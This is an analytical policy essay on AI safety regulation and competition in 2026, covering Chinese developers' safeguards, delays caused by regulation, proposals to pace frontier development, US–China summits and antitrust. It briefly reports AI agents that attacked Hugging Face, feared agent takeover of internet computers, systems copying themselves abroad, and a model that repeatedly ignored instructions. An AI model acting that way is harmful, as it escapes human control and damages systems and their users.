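There is no sign that the filing rules led companies to test for dangerous capabilities. Almost three years after the rules began, the three Chinese companies in the index had published almost nothing about such tests, and the filing system gave them much stronger reasons to test for political content than for biological risk.

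### Autumn 2026

Chinese developers' practices changed quickly between August and November. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 by mid-August but held back the weights for security reviews, then released them in stages. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

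In October, Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Tencent then limited the cybersecurity data it used to train its Hy4 model (Chang, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, 2026). According to Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4 and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.

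According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings of the outside evaluation it commissioned, and the fee did not depend on them. But if "0813" stands for 13 August, the report came out 15 weeks after that version of the model, too late to stop its release, though it could still improve the next one.

It is also unclear how much protection the new measures give. Anthropic, a competitor, said that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and that people could easily use it to produce harmful content (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

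Z.ai's refusals and filters mainly protect its own service, not downloaded copies. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Tencent did, may last longer, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skills. Withholding a model's weights gives defenders some time to prepare.

### Four possible causes of the shift

The timing is largely consistent with pressure from Chinese regulators. CNAS (2026) cites a July report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps even by barring public release. Analysts cited in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) warned the same month that regulation could change soon. A few weeks later, Z.ai delayed the release of its weights. In October the government announced draft export controls on AI, although Concordia AI does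 not expect them to end open release (*AI Safety in China*, 2026). Companies that take precautions now may hope to avoid stricter rules.

Framework 3.0 can't have started the shift, because Z.ai acted a month before it came out. Version 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment analysed in 2025, had already warned about loss of control, although Thorbecke writes that 3.0 adds this risk. Chinese developers had a year to respond to version 2.0 and published very little. Tech Policy Press infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so regulators were not demanding this much caution before the summer.

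EU law is the weakest explanation for the shift. Efficient Chinese models may fall below the threshold for the strictest duties, and the companies concentrated on cyberattacks rather than the full range of risks that the EU code covers. Still, the Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026, just as the shift began, and a system card would help a company comply.

Foreign demand is a more plausible explanation for some companies' behaviour than for others'. Moonshot AI has many American business users and could lose them if Washington restricted Chinese models. But customers may want the skills that Moonshot AI removed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because security teams can adapt them for defence. Foreign demand does not easily explain why Tencent, which uses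 its models heavily in its own Chinese businesses, published the long system card.

Growth in model capabilities best explains why the companies acted when they did and why they focused on hacking. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Concordia AI reported in August that its risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, though a recent update to its monitoring platform could account for part of the rise. OpenAI took its most expensive precautions when one of its models reached a critical level of cyberattack skill. Companies in both countries may therefore have been reacting to the same problem.

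Developers also have a commercial reason to hold back weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot AI staff, the research team preferred open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed, possibly for safety, commercial reasons or both. But commercial motives don't explain why Moonshot AI weakened a skill in a model whose weights it planned to publish.

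The most likely explanation is that stronger models created the danger and Chinese regulators gave companies a reason to show they were dealing with it. Foreign customers probably added some pressure on Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This explanation could easily be wrong about the regulators, because their most important conversations with companies took place in private.

### What rules cost in time

The clearest measured delays are fairly short, and several had little to do with tests for dangerous capabilities.

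| Product | Cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Ernie Bot, 2023 | China's new approval system | 168 days from first introduction to public release |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | EU privacy law | 64 days after its launch in about 180 other countries and territories |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy regulator's order | About four weeks offline |
| Anthropic's two best models, 2026 | US export controls | 19 days off the market |
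| Weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 2026 | The company's own security review | Probably about six weeks or less |

The European delays came from privacy law, years before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. The delays affected when Europeans could use a product but not how fast Google or OpenAI could build the next one. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of any delay caused by those duties or by SB 53. Large companies can write most of the documents while they finish a model, so the rules may mainly take up staff time.

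The American early-access period could also delay a release by less than the full 30 days, because the government can examine the model while the developer runs its own final tests. If those tests take three weeks, the extra wait is nine days. An unpublished framework makes this overlap harder to plan.

Removing dangerous skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to have reduced its general ability much. The model still ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index when Moonshot AI released it.

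### Do rules drive companies away?

Companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but said days later that it had no plans to leave. No leading developer has left California because of SB 53. This is weak evidence that the law is harmless, because moving hundreds of researchers is expensive and the law covers large developers wherever they are based.

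Critics make a stronger case about official discretion. Stratfor warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects any approval system to become a tool of political power. It prefers that companies share models with CAISI voluntarily a few weeks before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024. The Anthropic case supports both concerns, because a foreign bank that relied on Fable 5 would have learned that Washington could cut off its supplier without warning.

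Supporters of regulation reply that customers will adopt AI more readily when they know what a developer has tested and who is responsible for a failure. Wen argues, for example, that companies that follow Framework 3.0 will earn users' trust. There is little direct evidence of this effect, though European privacy and AI laws have not prevented wide use. Microsoft estimated that 44% of people in France and about 42% in Spain used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. But the countries with the highest use, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have fairly light rules, so income, language or government promotion may matter more than the law.

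Both arguments support clear rules over uncertain ones. A company can plan for a known three-week test, and its customers can read the result. A secret framework or a sudden ban makes it hard for the company to plan and gives its customers little information.

### Deadlines that could serve as tests

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Most of the companies it covers already follow California's, so researchers should look for changes where the two laws differ, such as in how quickly companies must report incidents. If reports that used to take two weeks start arriving within three days, New York's law is probably the cause.

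A better comparison would use the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. Among developers that train models above the law's computing threshold, researchers could compare those whose revenue grows past $500 million with similar ones that stay just below it. If the first group starts publishing fuller frameworks and testing more while the second doesn't, the law is having an effect. There will be few such companies. The comparison could also include Chinese developers if they start to train much larger models, since Z.ai's sales are already running well above the revenue threshold.

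In China, researchers could compare companies that sell mainly at home with those that sell mainly abroad. If the government passes an AI law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities and both groups begin testing at about the same time, domestic rules would be the likely cause. If only the exporters were testing before the law passed, foreign customers or foreign law probably mattered more. Researchers could also check whether companies pay for outside cyberattack tests of new models that are poor at hacking. If they do, something other than the models' capabilities must be prompting the tests.

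## Does a national lead leave room for caution?

Americans who want to stay ahead of China often argue that a country whose developers have a large enough lead can give up some of it for safety work and still be ahead. American developers were about four to eight months ahead on most tests in 2026, and that September the heads of the leading companies backed a slowdown. So far the companies have given up only weeks, and competition with one another seems to explain this better than competition with China.

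### What it takes to spend a lead

A developer can test a model for longer without losing its lead if its engineers build the next model in the meantime, but pausing work on the next model uses up some of that lead. A developer seven months ahead of a rival could pause four times for six weeks each and still be about six weeks ahead, as long as the rival didn't speed up.

A national lead can pay for such stops only if four things are true:

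1. The lead is real, and the people deciding know roughly how big it is.
2. It lasts long enough to use.
3. The leading companies in that country aren't racing one another.
4. Somebody has the power to spend it.

### How much of the lead is usable

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. The American lead in cyberattack capabilities was at the short end of the range. US officials also can't inspect unreleased Chinese models, so they would be wise to count on less time than the public tests suggest.

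Even a short lead can help. In early December 2026, US security agencies and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI urged moving quickly to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that new AI abilities of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models lacked a large lead. But replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and governments takes years, so a lead of a few months allows time for only the most urgent part of the work.

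Whether the lead would survive a slowdown depends on how much China's progress relies on America's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. If a third of Chinese progress came from following American developers, for example, a three-month American pause would shrink the lead by two months instead of three.

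Nobody knows the true share, and the effect might come late, since Chinese developers could spend the first months of a pause copying existing models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who thinks whoever wins the AI race "wins".

### Rivals in the same country

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the US–China race to artificial general intelligence was largely a Western story and that the contest ran mainly among American companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise traces the winner-takes-all account of the race mostly to US policymakers and think tanks.

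OpenAI's testing history fits this argument. Outside testers had far more time to test GPT-4, when no other company was close to OpenAI, than to test o3, after Google and Anthropic had caught up. The United States was ahead of China both times, so OpenAI's lead over its American rivals may have mattered more than the national lead. But automation and DeepSeek's progress may also explain part of the drop in testing time.

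Anthropic's newest precaution is more evidence of pressure from domestic competitors. In November 2026 it promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. A 90-day wait would be shorter than even a four-month lead over China, so competition from American companies is the likelier reason Anthropic chose 14 days.

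China would become more of a constraint if the waits added up. Häggström calculates that over six generations of models, 14-day waits would delay development by at most 84 days. By the same arithmetic, 90-day waits would delay it by about 18 months, far more than the American lead. That is an upper limit, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

Anthropic's own lead may also be small. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and that it plans to then use its lead for safety research, but CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

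### How hard China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is harder to defend for Chinese companies in 2026 than in 2025. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript from May in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was committed to building artificial general intelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot AI has the same goal and that other Chinese developers talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

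The Chinese government still mainly aims to use AI across many industries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans, by contrast, judge every development by whether it brings general intelligence closer. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese scientists tend to expect general intelligence to come slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. That expectation suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Chinese companies may therefore be racing without their government having decided to, much as American companies did.

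Chinese officials also describe the danger differently. The usual Western fear is that people could lose control of a very capable system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to such a system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Confidence in these measures could be misplaced if the system had already copied itself abroad.

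But Chinese views vary, and some officials and developers sound much like their American counterparts. Thorbecke quotes Wang Ruomeng of China's planning commission, who said AI safety is "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone". Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, said recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation. Thorbecke also thinks the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines it can't control, because it wants control itself, even while officials dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering.

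American officials worry more about losing the race. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China. Trump has described people who warn about AI as "very negative forces", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "guardrails" but said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.

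### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

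On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities worldwide. He thought recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

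1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to do this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

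Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but he did not propose to stop training. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because using the models of that time to study today's dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already publicly opposed slowing down.

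Anthropic offered outside evaluators unconditionally, but its support for limits on pace depended on other companies joining. Chen, citing Reuters, also reports that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while preserving the American lead over China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should police themselves and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Even if the proposal is right, rivals have a reason to distrust it, because a general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead.

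China had even less reason to accept. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that rules for AI should not lock in existing advantages. An agreement designed to preserve the American lead would require China to stay behind, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return. Trump also opposed a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

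A company could still pause without an agreement. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop its frontier training, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The developer would lose some time but not its whole position. Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

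### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* covers the earlier talks and the Beijing summit.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks between the two governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
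| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced a new dialogue on AI, without a matching American statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and plans for a channel to report incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions and on the need for guardrails |

The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump-Xi summit in September produced nothing binding, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

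Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, according to Bessent, was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But Thorbecke quotes Bessent's narrower wording, that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. The Chinese account had a single line on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

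BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that the US tightened limits on chip exports to China just before they met. None of the summit's published results limits how fast either country develops AI.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the US and China could cooperate on accidents without slowing down. Neither government wants an AI-driven cyberattack to spread through shared software and supply chains, so each has a reason to warn the other even if it has little trust in it. A working channel for reporting incidents would make AI development somewhat safer, but it would not show that a national lead leaves room for delay.

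### Who could decide to slow down

Neither the United States nor China has a body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models, a problem the Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but can't stop a release, while the security agencies have more power but less experience with testing.

Lifland and colleagues still think Washington could require companies to slow down immediately. It could order a temporary pause, or require them to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly the government can withdraw a model, but enforcing limits like these would require inspectors and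 a way to measure progress.

The Trump administration chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government that believes it is leading has therefore let competing companies decide how cautious to be.

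### Why companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement to delay better AI models could break the law even if every company wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978 a national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence.

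Companies may discuss safety methods, jointly ask for a new law, or decide separately to slow down. The legal risk grows when they promise one another to delay a product. Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they reached the same view.

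Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure the talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

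Antitrust guidance is probably enough to let companies share information about attacks and accidents. US regulators issued similar guidance for cybersecurity in 2014. Guidance would give less protection to an agreement to slow down, because regulators can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. An antitrust exemption would give companies more certainty, but they might use it to protect their profits or keep out smaller rivals.

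A law that made every frontier developer wait 90 days would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation with such a speed limit, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators.

### The case for keeping the lead first

The strongest argument for protecting the lead is that the country that catches up may be less careful. Chorzempa says Chinese developers expect American companies to solve the hard problems of controlling and securing AI, and plan to build on that work. If those developers reached the frontier first, they could have the most dangerous models without having done the necessary safety research. The United States also can't easily check whether China has slowed down, and it might not be able to win back a lead it gave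 up.

Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid "squandering our advantage". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as stricter chip controls. In principle, a country could then give up part of its lead to take precautions and use those controls to protect the rest. But in the race models, making a rival more hostile can cancel out the safety benefit of a bigger lead.

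Some people would wait as long as possible before using the lead for caution. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander prefers a pause by every country or, failing that, by the most careful companies. If neither happens, Alexander wants to keep open his "plan C", in which careful companies race ahead, make their most powerful AI safer and release it just before less careful rivals can overtake them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is much the same as open nationalism, since people following either plan race because they trust themselves more than their rivals.

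Waiting to stop may let people learn more about the final danger by studying more capable models, but it also makes stopping harder. If AI research tripled the pace of progress, a seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index would grow from about 8 points to about 25, so a company would have to give up far more capability for each month of caution.

How much of a lead over China is worth risking for safety depends on what would happen if China caught up. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to disable its rivals' defences will want to keep almost all of the lead. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real dilemma but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. If he is right, losing the lead would be damaging but bearable, and a country could risk more of it for safety.

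### Giving up time while ahead

The clearest evidence for the claim would be a company adopting a 60- or 90-day wait on its own while well ahead of its American rivals. Anthropic's six-week training delay is partial evidence. Investors don't seem to have reacted badly to it, since Parekh reports in a December post that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

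Researchers could also compare how long companies test their models with the size of their lead over the nearest domestic rival and over the nearest foreign rival. If testing gets longer only when the domestic lead grows, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the race is probably right, and a bigger national lead would do little to make companies more cautious.

A long American pause would show how much China's AI progress depends on following the United States. If China's lag shrank by as many months as the pause lasted, Leavy's worry would look justified. A much smaller drop would support Lifland and colleagues. A six-week pause is too short for this test, because current estimates of the lag differ by several months.

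Chinese companies were behind in the autumn of 2026 when Z.ai delayed publishing its weights and Moonshot AI weakened its model's hacking skills, which is some evidence that companies don't need to lead to be cautious. For governments, the most useful case would be a president who required a delay because they believed the United States was comfortably ahead. Trump believed in September that it was, but used this as a reason to keep going.
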